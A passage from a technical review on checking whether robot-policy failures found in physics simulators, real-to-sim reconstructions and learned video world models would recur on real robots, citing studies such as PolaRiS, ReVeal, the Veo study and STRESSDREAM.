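The threshold explains only some of the artifacts. On RoboDojo, PhysX runs on a GPU, where it generates contacts with different code than on a CPU. In one run, a tube overlapped a rack by about 13 mm and shot out at 2.6 m/s. When the team ran the same step on a CPU, the tube did not overlap the rack and stayed slow. The team has not traced the cause.

Correctly measured overlaps can also cause violent ejections. In a standard test scene where a heavy cube lands on a light one, the cubes overlapped by 32 mm in PhysX, which then ejected the light cube at 63 m/s. The new threshold made no difference because GJK had measured this overlap correctly.

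MuJoCo produced faults of this kind too, but they were rarer and slower. Artifacts appeared in 2 of 400 LIBERO runs and 5 of 300 RoboCasa runs. In one of these runs, MuJoCo calculated that a mug had penetrated a microwave by 243 mm, although its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug jumped out of the gripper and the run failed.

Some scenes are faulty before the robot moves. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, objects begin up to 38 mm inside the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. The VLA π0.5 succeeded about as often from these states (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%), so the fault seems harmless here. It could matter more in a scenario search that places objects automatically and starts the policy without waiting for them to settle.

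On RoboLab, objects sometimes stick to a gripper that has opened. This error causes no sudden jump, so the team wrote a separate rule that flags an object if, half a second after the gripper opens, it touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 runs. The team checked 20 of these and found that in 10, the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. A failure to release an object is therefore also worth checking before a physical trial.

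### Thin walls and failure searches

All five tasks where artifacts were common involve putting an object into a thin-walled container. A search that can vary the container's shape or the object's position could converge on such geometries, since it selects for whatever lowers the simulated success rate. Zhou and colleagues audited only fixed benchmarks, so their figures do not show what share of a search's candidates would be artifacts. It could be much higher than in a benchmark's version of the same task, or close to zero if none of the candidates involve thin walls.

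A team therefore has to check its own candidates. If a flagged failure passes on replay, the team can repair the engine and run the policy afresh on the same scenario several times. The candidate is worth a physical trial if the policy still fails, but if the policy now succeeds, the team can drop the candidate and save time on the robot.

A clean audit rules out only errors that produce strange motion. If the friction on the simulated can is too low, the can will slip out of the gripper and fall at a normal speed, so SimuGuard will not flag it.

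## Checking whether rendering or scene reconstruction caused the failure

A simulated failure can be false even when the physics engine computes every contact correctly, because the policy works from rendered images and handles modelled objects. If the rendered can appears 2 cm to the left of the shape that the gripper touches, the policy will reach for the image and close the gripper on empty space. Such mismatches are a particular concern in *real-to-sim reconstruction*, in which software builds the simulated scene from photographs, video or scans of a real one.

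### From a video to a simulated scene

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a typical pipeline. A person films the workspace for two to five minutes, moving slowly to avoid blur. Software then works out the camera's position in each frame by matching details that appear in several frames. The person also places a printed board of known size in the scene, because video alone does not show whether a table is one metre wide or two.

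The next step is *Gaussian splatting*, which represents the scene as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, orientation, size, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the renderer projects the blobs onto the camera's view and blends them in order of depth. Training adjusts the blobs to minimise the difference between the rendered images Î_i and the video frames I_i:

Σ_i ‖Î_i − I_i‖²

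PolaRiS uses flat disks as its blobs and adds two loss terms that align them with surfaces. The trained scene can be viewed from new angles, which matters because many policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds work only for a fixed camera.

The fit is poor where the video contains little information. Blobs called *floaters* can end up in empty air because they happen to reproduce the training frames. Surfaces that the camera barely captured come out blurred or with holes.

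The physics engine also needs a mesh, because a gripper would pass straight through the blobs. PolaRiS makes this mesh by computing depth maps from the blobs and merging them. The images still come from the blobs, so the surface the policy sees may differ from the one the gripper touches. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt their own scenes with PolaRiS and got a slightly uneven tabletop mesh. They had to add an invisible flat surface, mainly to keep objects such as markers from rolling away.

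Objects that the robot will move need separate models. PolaRiS passes photographs of each object to TRELLIS, a generative model that produces a 3D shape and invents any side the photographs do not show. The physics engine often approximates this shape with convex pieces, which can fill in a hollow. The developer then places the objects, robot and cameras in a common coordinate system. SimFoundry's automatic reconstructions misplaced objects by an average of 6 mm in uncluttered scenes and 18 mm where other objects hid much of them. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object cut these errors to 4 and 7 mm.

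Finally, each object needs a mass and a friction value. PolaRiS uses the simulator's default contact settings and lets the user estimate masses, while SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate both mass and friction.

| Step | Possible error | How the policy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Blur or holes where there were few views | The image is unlike anything in training, and the policy moves erratically |
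| Splatting | Floaters | A floater hides the can or looks like another object |
| Object model | Invented far side, filled hollow | The gripper misses a handle, or the can rests on top of a solid basket |
| Scale and alignment | Object too large, or image and collision shape out of register | The gripper cannot fit around the can, or closes beside it |
| Camera placement | Wrong height or angle | The policy misjudges where things are |
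| Mass and friction | Wrong values | The can slips, or the basket tips over |

### Flaws added on purpose

*YUBI-Real2Sim* measures how such flaws affect policy success by damaging only the splatted background. The physics, objects, starting positions and random seeds stay the same, so a change in success can be attributed to the images. Each robot has two arms with a fisheye camera on each wrist, and each policy made 80 attempts per task in each version of a scene.

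One edit cut a wide hole in the reconstructed room above the table. In one scene, this reduced a policy's successes at putting a pen in a box from 25 of 80 to 7 of 80. The ceiling is irrelevant to the task, but a fisheye camera captures a lot of it. In another scene, a narrower hole reduced one policy's successes at putting tape in a box from 15 to 1, and the other policy's from 14 to 9. A developer looking for failures in these damaged scenes would find many that the holes had caused. Policies that use cameras with a narrower field of view might be less affected.

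Most of this damage did not show up in the policy rankings. With holes or floaters, simulation ranked the two policies correctly in seven of nine comparisons, down from eight. The ranking that changed was in the tape comparison, where the policies had been only one success apart. A warped table surface changed none of the rankings.

Success rates were already off by an average of 31 percentage points before the damage. Some of this error may come from how the simulator handles grasping. It attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, to avoid the gradual slipping that MuJoCo's soft contacts allow. A search in this simulator therefore could not find a failure in which the object slips from the gripper.

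The study also tested whether common image-quality scores could be used to detect an unreliable scene. In 45 decisions about whether a ranking would be reliable, the best score gave the correct answer 32 times, compared with 35 for always answering "reliable".

### Rebuilding the same scene in different ways

Reconstruction software can introduce large errors on its own. In *ReVeal*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt each of eight robot workspaces with three splatting methods. The three versions of a workspace used the same phone video, objects and robot model, so they differed mainly in the background. Three policies, each trained for the task, made 50 attempts in every version and 50 on the real humanoid robot.

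The first method, 2DGS, uses flat disks like those in PolaRiS. The second, PGSR, is designed to reconstruct flat surfaces better. The third, PGSR-D, was developed for the study and adds depth estimates from a neural network. These estimates help with blank walls and glossy tables, which have little detail to match between frames.

| Method | Similarity of rendered and real images (DINOv2) | Pearson correlation of success rates | Average error in success rate |
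|---|---|---|---|
| 2DGS | 0.44 | 0.77 | 24.6 points |
| PGSR | 0.58 | 0.85 | 15.2 points |
| PGSR-D | 0.73 | 0.96 | 5.0 points |

The choice of method therefore changed the average error by about 20 points. The errors are absolute values, so they include false successes as well as false failures.

DINOv2 in the table is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, or *features*, which some VLAs use as input. Across the 24 reconstructions, similarity in these features had a correlation of 0.80 with the agreement between simulated and real success rates. Two conventional scores had lower correlations, at 0.51 for PSNR (based on pixel differences) and 0.23 for SSIM (based on local brightness, contrast and structure). Conventional scores also performed poorly in *YUBI-Real2Sim*. However, PGSR-D was best on every measure and 2DGS worst, so almost any score that separates the three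 methods would show some correlation.

Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, changed the objects as well as the background. They built two simulated copies of one two-armed robot station from the same photographs and video. The default copy followed a recipe inspired by PolaRiS, in which TRELLIS generated each object from one photograph, a person judged its size by eye, and its mass and friction stayed at the physics engine's defaults. The other copy used a pipeline from Kaedim, their employer. That pipeline estimates size from a printed board, assigns physical values to each object and uses more exact collision shapes for many of them.

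Two policies each attempted five tasks, 20 times per task in each copy and on the real robot. An outside evaluator ran and scored the real-robot trials. Across the ten policy-task pairs, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.90 in Kaedim's copy and 0.51 in the default one. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.87, so the correlations alone don't show that Kaedim's copy is better. The average error is stronger evidence. It was 7.0 percentage points in Kaedim's copy and 17.5 in the default one, and the interval for that difference runs from 5.0 to 17.1.

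The clearest false failure involves π0.5 moving a latte cup onto a board. The policy scored an average of 3.65 points out of 10 on the robot, 3.75 in Kaedim's copy and 0.25 in the default copy. A developer using the default copy would have concluded that the policy could hardly move the cup. The cause is unknown because the copies differ in shape, scale, texture, physics and background. Collision shapes are one possible cause, since the default recipe filled in the hollows of a bowl and a mug.

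Kaedim's copy also matched scores much better than it matched failures. Verma and colleagues compared how far each run got through the task before it stopped. The distributions from simulation and reality differed by 42 for Kaedim's copy and 48.5 for the default one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). Chance explains part of both figures, because each distribution comes from only 20 runs.

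One mismatch between simulation and hardware appeared in both simulated copies of the scene. When MolmoAct2 tried to stack two blocks, 13 of its 20 real attempts scored zero, but none of its 40 simulated attempts did. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm, which both copies share, causes the mismatch. If they are right, a better reconstruction of the scene would not make these failures appear in simulation.

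Some caution is warranted because the team has an interest in the result and built the competing copy themselves. They used one photograph per object for that copy, while PolaRiS uses several.

### High correlation with many false failures

In SimFoundry's Stack Dishware task, a robot puts a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. Ranawaka and colleagues report these success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulation |
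|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The simulator does well on correlation (0.883) and MMRV (0), but π0 failed 66% of its simulated attempts and none of its real ones. If a developer simulated 100 layouts per policy and then tried every failure once on the robot, there would be 202 simulated failures to test, and at these rates about 60 (30%) would fail again. All 60 would come from GR00T N1.6, which fails 60% of the time on the robot anyway.

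Simulation also underestimated success rates in two other multi-step tasks. It was much more accurate for short tasks. For the five policies tested on putting a marker in a cup, every simulated success rate was within 8 percentage points of the real one.

Another experiment helps locate the false failures in Store Marker, one of the longer tasks, where the robot opens a drawer, puts a marker inside and closes it. π0 succeeded in 48% of real attempts but only 4% of simulated ones. When the simulation started with the drawer already open, it succeeded in 52%. This implies that π0 opened the simulated drawer only about 8% of the time (0.04/0.52), compared with at least 48% for the real one, so the drawer is the first thing to check. SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate the position, friction and damping of drawer joints, and a bad estimate could make the drawer hard to open. The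 policy might also have trouble recognising the rendered handle.

Ranawaka and colleagues also tested the policies in the scenes they had rebuilt with PolaRiS, using SimFoundry's object models. π0's success at stacking dishware fell from 34% to 0%, and π0.5's from 64% to 8%. Since the object models were the same, the background and its rendering probably explain much of the drop. But the comparison leaves out the brief training on simulated images that PolaRiS relies on.

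### Adapting the policy or correcting the simulator

In that step, Jain and colleagues trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data were about 350 demonstrations from 15 scenes that they did not use for testing. The correlation between simulated and real scores then averaged 0.9 over six tasks, and the lowest was 0.81. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

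Extra training complicates a failure search because it changes the policy. If the developer plans to deploy the original policy, a candidate failure found with the adapted version might not occur on the robot, even if the simulator is perfect. The physical trials should use whichever version the developer will deploy.

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, leave the policies alone and correct the simulator instead. They scan the scene with a phone, whose colours differ from those of the robot's cameras. From five pairs of rendered and real images, they fit a formula that converts each colour p:

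f(p) = f₀ + f₁p + f₂p²

The simulation represents a plush toy and a rope as networks of small masses joined by springs, which are adjusted until the simulated object moves as it did in a video of a person handling it. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates with both corrections, and with each one removed. For the rigid block, the version without fitted physics has altered friction instead.

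| | Packing a toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| No fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |

Wrong colours did the most harm in block pushing, where they changed how the robot pushed the block, and wrong physics did the most in packing the soft toy. A developer therefore can't assume the same kind of error matters most in every task.

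Jain and colleagues concluded that rendering was the main source of error in their setup. They first gave a policy real camera images while the real arm copied a simulated arm's joint positions, and performance did not drop. They then gave it rendered images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's joint positions, and performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. But in the second test the arm handled simulated objects, so errors in their mass, friction or shape may also have contributed. The first test shows only that the simulated arm's motion was accurate enough.

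The correlations for PolaRiS and the soft-body simulator are similar but not directly comparable, because PolaRiS tested general-purpose policies in scenes they had not trained in, while Zhang and colleagues trained each policy on 39 to 60 demonstrations of the task it would perform.

### Checking a candidate from a reconstructed scene

None of these studies ran a scenario search, so they do not measure how often a search that varies object positions or camera angles finds failures caused by rendering flaws, as it can find failures caused by physics errors. Five checks can help determine whether the reconstruction caused a particular failure.

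The tester can **replay a successful real run** in the reconstruction, using the same motor commands and starting positions. This test involves no images, so a failure points to the geometry, alignment or physics. A few failed replays are normal, because fixed commands cannot correct small errors as a policy would. Zhang and colleagues replayed hundreds of real runs. Of those that succeeded on the real robot, 81% also succeeded in simulation for toy packing, 92% for rope threading and 79% for block pushing. The tester should therefore replay several recordings. If most of them fail, the scene needs repair before policy failures in it are useful evidence.

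Recordings usually exist only for ordinary layouts, so a good result on them is evidence that the scene is accurate overall, but not that it is accurate for the particular candidate failure. A good result also doesn't rule out a rendering problem.

**Compare real and rendered images through the policy's own features.** For this check, the tester sets up the candidate's objects on the real table and photographs them with the robot's cameras, without running the policy. The photograph I and the matching rendered image Î then go through the part of the policy that processes images, written φ here. The cosine similarity of the two results is

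S = φ(I)·φ(Î) / (‖φ(I)‖ ‖φ(Î)‖)

and it equals 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. There is no universal pass mark. In *ReVeal*, PGSR-D averaged only 0.73 with DINOv2, yet its simulated success rates were off by just 5 points. A better yardstick is the similarity between two photographs of the same scene, or between real and rendered images of layouts where the policy succeeds in both settings. A much lower value for the candidate suggests that the policy is reacting to the rendering.

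A small floater beside the gripper may hardly affect features of the whole image, so the tester should also watch the rendered video of the failed run. However, a scene that looks realistic can still have inaccurate geometry. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), all 18 reconstructed scenes passed a visual check, but their average depth error was about 8 cm.

The tester can **film more views of any area that looks blurred or incomplete**, then retrain the splats and rerun the policy with everything else unchanged. *YUBI-Real2Sim* tested the effect of using fewer views. Simulation still ranked eight of nine pairs correctly with one forward view per video frame instead of nine, but only six when 30% of the frames were also randomly discarded.

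SimFoundry's automatic method erases the objects from the original video and fills in the background behind them. This can also create floaters, false material that hangs around the table and partly hides the objects. Filming the scene again with the objects cleared away avoids this, but a person then has to align the new background by hand. In a comparison over five scenes, the hand-aligned backgrounds matched the real video less closely than the automatic ones, so the tester should check the alignment again after replacing a background.

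Before moving the camera slightly, the tester should confirm that the simulated camera is in the right place. Verma and colleagues had to discard six complete sets of runs because the camera was at the wrong height. They caught the mistake only because their software compared the settings of every run, since it wasn't visible in the scores.

The tester then shifts the simulated camera slightly, within the accuracy of the real mount. A floater close to the lens will move a long way across the image, and a hole may drop out of view. If the policy fails from the original viewpoint but succeeds from most of the others, a local flaw in the reconstruction is a likely cause. The policy might instead be sensitive to camera position, in which case small shifts should also cause failures in some layouts where it normally succeeds.

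The tester can **swap the object's model**, preferably changing the collision shape first and leaving the appearance alone. If the collision shape's convex pieces fill the inside of a basket, the can will come to rest on top, and a more exact collision shape will fix the failure without changing the starting image. If the failure remains, the tester can replace the visible model, for example with one from a different generator. Two generators are unlikely to produce the same wrong handle on the far side of a mug, so a failure that persists after the swap is more credible.

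Each of these comparisons needs enough runs to rule out chance. When Verma and colleagues repeated some of their tests with the same settings, MolmoAct2's average score for putting bottles in a bin was 3.45, 5.95 and 6.50 out of 20 in three batches of 20 runs each. If the tester had replaced the bottle models after the first batch, the new models would have appeared to raise the score by more than 70%.

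## Confirming failures found in learned video world models

A *video world model* is a neural network that generates the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions. Testers can use one in place of a physics engine and a reconstructed scene, so they don't have to build collision shapes or estimate friction. They can also test scenes with cloth, liquids or people, which physics engines handle poorly. But the model does not compute contact forces or track where objects are, so testers can't trace a failure to a bad contact as Zhou and colleagues did. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that objects in generated videos may appear, vanish or change shape in ways that violate physics. If such an error makes the policy fail, the model's output does not mark the failure as false.

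### Running a policy inside a video model

A run starts with images from the robot's cameras, which the policy uses to compute a chunk of actions. The video model takes the same images and the actions and generates the next few frames. Most current models do this by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The policy computes its next actions from the generated frames, and the loop repeats. When the run ends, a person or a vision-language model labels the video as a success or a failure.

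Errors can build up in this loop. If the model draws the can 2 cm too far to the left, the policy reaches for it there, and the model generates the next frames based on that reach.

Many policies also need the robot's joint positions. If the tester feeds back the last command, the policy receives the position the arm was sent to, even if the arm hit something on the way. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) avoids this by training one model to predict the robot's state along with the video.

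### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) compares such a loop with a real robot in more than 1,600 physical trials. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, to generate video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The robot, an ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras, whose views the team tiled into one image so that the model generates them together.

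Eight versions of a VLA attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions were misspelled, reworded or in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

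The team also tested scenes made by editing photographs. An image generator changed the overhead view, and another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth on the table, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The Veo model simulates the policy for the whole episode, whereas RoboART evaluates only the edited photograph. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table as closely as it could and ran five of the policies there.

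For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and a new object most. Across these four kinds of change, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. Because the MMRV is above zero, the model also put at least one pair of changes in the wrong order. If it misordered only one pair, the real success rates for those two changes differed by about 12 percentage points.

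In the generated videos, many failures with new objects also seemed to occur because the policy went for a more familiar object instead. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana. A developer could test this explanation on the robot by checking which object the arm approaches.

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated pairs of images and requests. It used a language model to keep only pairs that had a hazard and some ambiguity, and that required both the image and the request to judge the danger. The paper shows two of the resulting failures. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told "close the laptop", it did so without first removing a pair of scissors.

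Both behaviours recurred when the team staged the scenes with real props. The reproduction rate is unknown, because the study doesn't report how many unsafe behaviours the model predicted, how many of them the team staged or how many runs each one took.

### False failures and false successes

The Veo model predicted success rates lower than the real ones in both ordinary and edited scenes, so some of its predicted failures must have been false. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of real runs and 50% of generated runs of the same scenes. Then at least 20 of every 100 generated runs fail where the robot would succeed, so at most 30 of the 50 generated failures can recur on the real robot.

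In one visible error in the Veo study, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An invented object can block the arm or distract the policy, so the run may fail for a reason that does not exist on the real table. According to the study, contact with small objects is a particular weakness of the model.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found the opposite error. They altered the commands recorded from successful runs in which a Franka arm picked up a cup and put it down, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered commands on the arm to see which failed. They then gave the same commands and starting images to Ctrl-World, a published video model they had adapted to the scene using only successful runs.

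To score the generated videos automatically, they compared each prediction ẑ with the recorded outcomes of the failed run (y⁻) and of the original successful run (y⁺):

s = d(ẑ, y⁻) − d(ẑ, y⁺)

Here d is the distance between two images after a neural network has compressed them. A positive s means the prediction looks more like the success. The value of s was positive for 65 of 71 commands that had failed on the arm.

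This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In a test with 15 failed runs, s was positive for 13, but at least two of the three human raters saw a success in only 8 of the generated videos. The raters also saw a success in 3 of 5 videos generated from commands that had worked. The model therefore showed success almost as often for commands that failed (53%) as for commands that worked (60%).

A model like this produces both kinds of error at once, and its failures say little about the robot. Let b be the robot's baseline failure rate, h the share of real failures that the model also shows as failures, and f the share of real successes that it shows as failures. If one real failure counts as confirmation, the expected reproduction rate is

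bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The raters' judgments give h = 7/15 and f = 2/5. If the robot fails 20% of the time, about 23% of the model's failures would recur on the robot, hardly better than the 20% expected from choosing scenes at random.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on 90 of the failed runs, 24 altered runs that had still succeeded, and 31 ordinary successes. The raters now saw a failure in all 15 videos of failed commands and a success in all 5 videos of working ones. Over two sets of tests, s was positive for 10 of 30 failures, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained for just as long on only the ordinary successes. Five working commands are too few to show that false failures are rare. The true share of working commands that the model shows failing, f, could be as high as 45%, in which case only about 36% of the model's failures would recur at the same baseline.

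A model can lower its rate of false successes by predicting failure more often, so a lower rate alone does not show that the model has improved. Xu and colleagues also tested models that output a success score. On one group of simulated tasks, one such model gave high scores to only 2.5% of failed runs, but low scores to 99% of successful ones. Their repair is specific to the task as well, since training on cup failures did not clearly help the model predict the outcome of picking up a cube.

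### Why failures are hard to generate

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on them has few examples of a gripper rising empty, so it may draw the object in the gripper whether or not the fingers caught it. When a model renders a missed grasp as a successful lift, Wang and colleagues call it an *interaction hallucination*.

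Adding failures from a physics simulator to ProWorld's training data reduced such errors. A program replays a successful simulated grasp with the arm slightly off target and, if the object hardly rises, saves the run as a missed grasp. After training on these examples, the model shows a banana staying on the table when the gripper lifts without it, and only one side of a cloth folding when only one gripper holds it.

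Wang and colleagues compared generated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. The correlation was 0.93 without the simulated failures and 0.95 with them. The fitted lines reveal more about the errors. If x is the real success rate in percent and y the generated one, the lines are

without failure data: y = 0.76x + 18.41

with failure data: y = 0.82x + 10.53

For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time on the robot, the success rate in the generated videos is 26% without the failure data and 19% with it. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, the rates are 87% and 84%. The failure data removes many false successes for weak policies, but the model still slightly underestimates strong ones, so a search for a strong policy's failures will still find some false failures.

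Tu and colleagues train their video model on altered actions that have no matching video. They reward the model when its video follows the actions and looks physically plausible. This avoids having to collect failures, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, and nobody executed the altered actions to see what would really happen.

### How, when and where a policy fails

Even if a policy fails both in a generated video and on the robot, it may fail in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with reference runs of the same policies. Most of the reference runs came from the physics simulators RoboTwin and LIBERO, but 400 came from a real G1 humanoid.

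They tested three things:

- **Type of failure.** Experts labelled each failed run as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one.
- **Stage of failure.** They also marked the step of the task at which the run went decisively wrong.
- **Failure boundary.** Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps until they found two neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They kept 60 such pairs in each simulator, then measured the success rates again with new random seeds to remove selection bias.

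They also ran the reference simulator twice to see how much the results vary by chance. The table shows the results for RoboTwin.

| Measure | Simulator run twice | Best video model | Worst video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each failure type occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 points | 33.5 points |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Correlation of stage failure rates across policies | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
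| Boundary pairs in the right order, position | 100% | 69% | 49% |
| Boundary pairs in the right order, orientation | 95% | 59% | 26% |
| Boundary pairs in the right order, size | 100% | 76% | 29% |

DW05, the video model that best tracked success rates, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stages. In a task where the robot sorts blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and at placing a block in 16%. In videos from another model, DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on those videos would collect more demonstrations of placing, although the policy fails more often at grasping.

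The boundary results matter most for a scenario search, which depends on the model responding to changes in the scene. In 400 of 420 comparisons on RoboTwin, the video models understated how much the success rate changed. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an increase.

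On LIBERO, the models often underestimated success so much that they missed the boundary between success and failure. When a book stood at an angle of 40 degrees, a policy put it in its holder every time, and at 50 degrees it succeeded 70% of the time. Three models predicted total failure at both angles. A search using these models would return either angle as a severe failure, although the policy did not fail at 40 degrees.

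For the G1, Zhang and colleagues compared six models on two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. On average, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 9 to 24 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on the task. A2World was the best of the six at comparing policies by failure type in sweeping, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation for clothes was −0.21. Zhang and colleagues did not test failure boundaries on the real robot. They also did not repeat the real runs to measure chance variation, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the models.

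### High scores in a learned simulator

The errors of a learned model matter more once an algorithm starts optimizing against it. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, documents a clear case with the four-legged ANYmal. The simulator predicts 45 numbers, including joint angles, speeds and torques, instead of video, but like a video model it takes its own predictions as input.

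Singh rebuilt the simulator three times from the 200 seconds of walking data that its developers released, and trained a policy inside each version. These policies had predicted scores of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the developers' version. Singh then ran all four in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The three higher-scoring policies fell in every episode, while the fourth fell in 10%.

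The released data contained no falls, so the simulators rebuilt from it rarely predicted them, and at most 0.2% of the episodes they generated ended in a fall. Training then led the policies to movements unlike any in the data, for which the simulators wrongly predicted success.

The audit also found false failures. Singh trained a new simulator on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including many from clumsy policies, and ran the developers' own walking policy inside it. The policy had fallen in 1 of 80 episodes in MuJoCo but fell in 15.5% of episodes in the new simulator. At these rates, no more than about one in twelve of the predicted falls could recur in MuJoCo. Singh used no physical robot and built the MuJoCo model by hand, so these results show disagreement between two simulators, not how often failures recur on hardware.

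### Steering a video toward failure

A video model can generate different outcomes from the same images and actions, depending on the noise it starts from. Suppose a robot drops an open bag from high above a table and the contents spill in 2% of generated videos. A tester who generates five videos will miss the spill about 90% of the time.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for starting noise that produces the failure. The tester describes it in words, such as "the coffee beans spill", and a vision-language model estimates whether the video o matches the description ℓ. The score is

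C(o; ℓ) = log p(yes | o, ℓ) − log p(no | o, ℓ)

The program calculates which changes to the video would raise this score, adjusts the noise in roughly that direction and generates the video again. For robot arms, it does this ten times.

Unrestricted, this procedure can push the noise into patterns that the model never met in training, and the videos become implausible. STRESSDREAM therefore penalizes noise that no longer looks random, using three terms. One keeps its overall size typical. For noise made of D independent random numbers ε, the length ‖ε‖ is nearly always close to √D, so the penalty is

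(‖ε‖ − √D)²

Ctrl-World uses 57,600 numbers, so the length of the vector they form should stay near 240. Another term penalizes correlations between the numbers, and the last term penalizes patterns that repeat across the image.

Seo and colleagues tested these penalties on a toy car whose steering reverses at random 20% of the time. Because they knew the car's exact rules, they could calculate which drives might enter a forbidden circle. With the penalties, the program found most of the possible failures and seldom produced impossible ones, but it produced many impossible ones when the penalties were removed.

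They then took 100 failed runs from six robot-arm tasks and gave the starting images and actions to a version of Ctrl-World trained on both successes and failures. Steering produced the failure in 94% of cases, compared with 54% for unsteered videos. Since all 100 runs had failed, the test didn't measure how often steering would produce a failure from actions that always work.

Some other examples are reassuring. The program made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, and it did not make sticky candies spill. It also could not produce collisions using a driving model that had never trained on them. But this means steering cannot reveal failures missing from the training data. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a future can be plausible under the model but physically impossible.

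Steering makes a physical test more necessary. An ordinary scenario search already tends to select scenarios in which the simulator is wrong, and steering also selects the random draws in which it is wrong. The vision-language model's score can also rise without the described event happening in the video, because the program may exploit weaknesses in that model.

A steered video shows that the model can produce the failure, but not how often. The tester should therefore generate the same scenario many times with ordinary noise. If 3 of 100 unsteered videos show the failure and the robot fails at the same rate, 20 robot trials would still have about a 54% chance of producing no failure, so a lack of failures in those trials would not show that the video was wrong.

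### Checking a generated failure before the robot trial

Before choosing candidates, the tester can measure the video model's false successes and false failures on the task by running the starting images and commands from real recordings through the model. The recordings must include real failures to reveal false successes, and real successes to reveal false failures.

Xu and colleagues add a check on image quality. They divide the average distance between real successful and failed outcomes by the model's average error on successful runs. If the ratio is below 1, the model's error is larger than the visible difference it has to predict. An earlier test with a sponge had ratios of 0.73 and 0.52, and they withdrew their conclusions from it.

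Another useful test is to run a policy with a known success rate inside the model, because this includes the errors that build up as the policy and model interact. In Singh's audit of 19 learned simulators, ranking them by this test matched the quality of the policies trained in them much more closely than ranking them by short-range prediction error. All 18 simulators that Singh fine-tuned predicted the next step better than the original, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

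To check an individual candidate failure, the tester should look for the earliest physically impossible event in the video. If an object appears, vanishes or jumps into the gripper before the failure, the policy was responding to a false scene from then on. The tester can regenerate the run from the last frame before that event, with fresh noise, and drop the candidate if the failure no longer occurs.

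Candidate failures from edited photographs need an extra check, because the image editor may have drawn an object at an impossible size or given it a different shape in each camera view. After building the physical scene, the tester can photograph it with the robot's cameras and rerun the video model from those photographs. If the policy now succeeds in most generated runs, the edited image probably caused the original failure. If the policy still fails, the tester can run it on the robot and compare the type and stage of any failure with those in the video.

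## Screening candidates across simulators and randomized physics

Tracing a contact force or reviewing a generated video takes a person's time, and a search can return hundreds of candidate failures. A developer can first shorten the list with cheaper tests that run mostly unattended:

1. Rerun each candidate with fresh random seeds.
2. Vary friction, mass, latency and camera position within their measured uncertainty.
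3. Run the scenario in a second physics engine.
4. Reduce each scenario to the parts that matter and group duplicates.
5. Rank what remains.

A candidate survives a test if the policy still fails.

### Rerunning with fresh seeds

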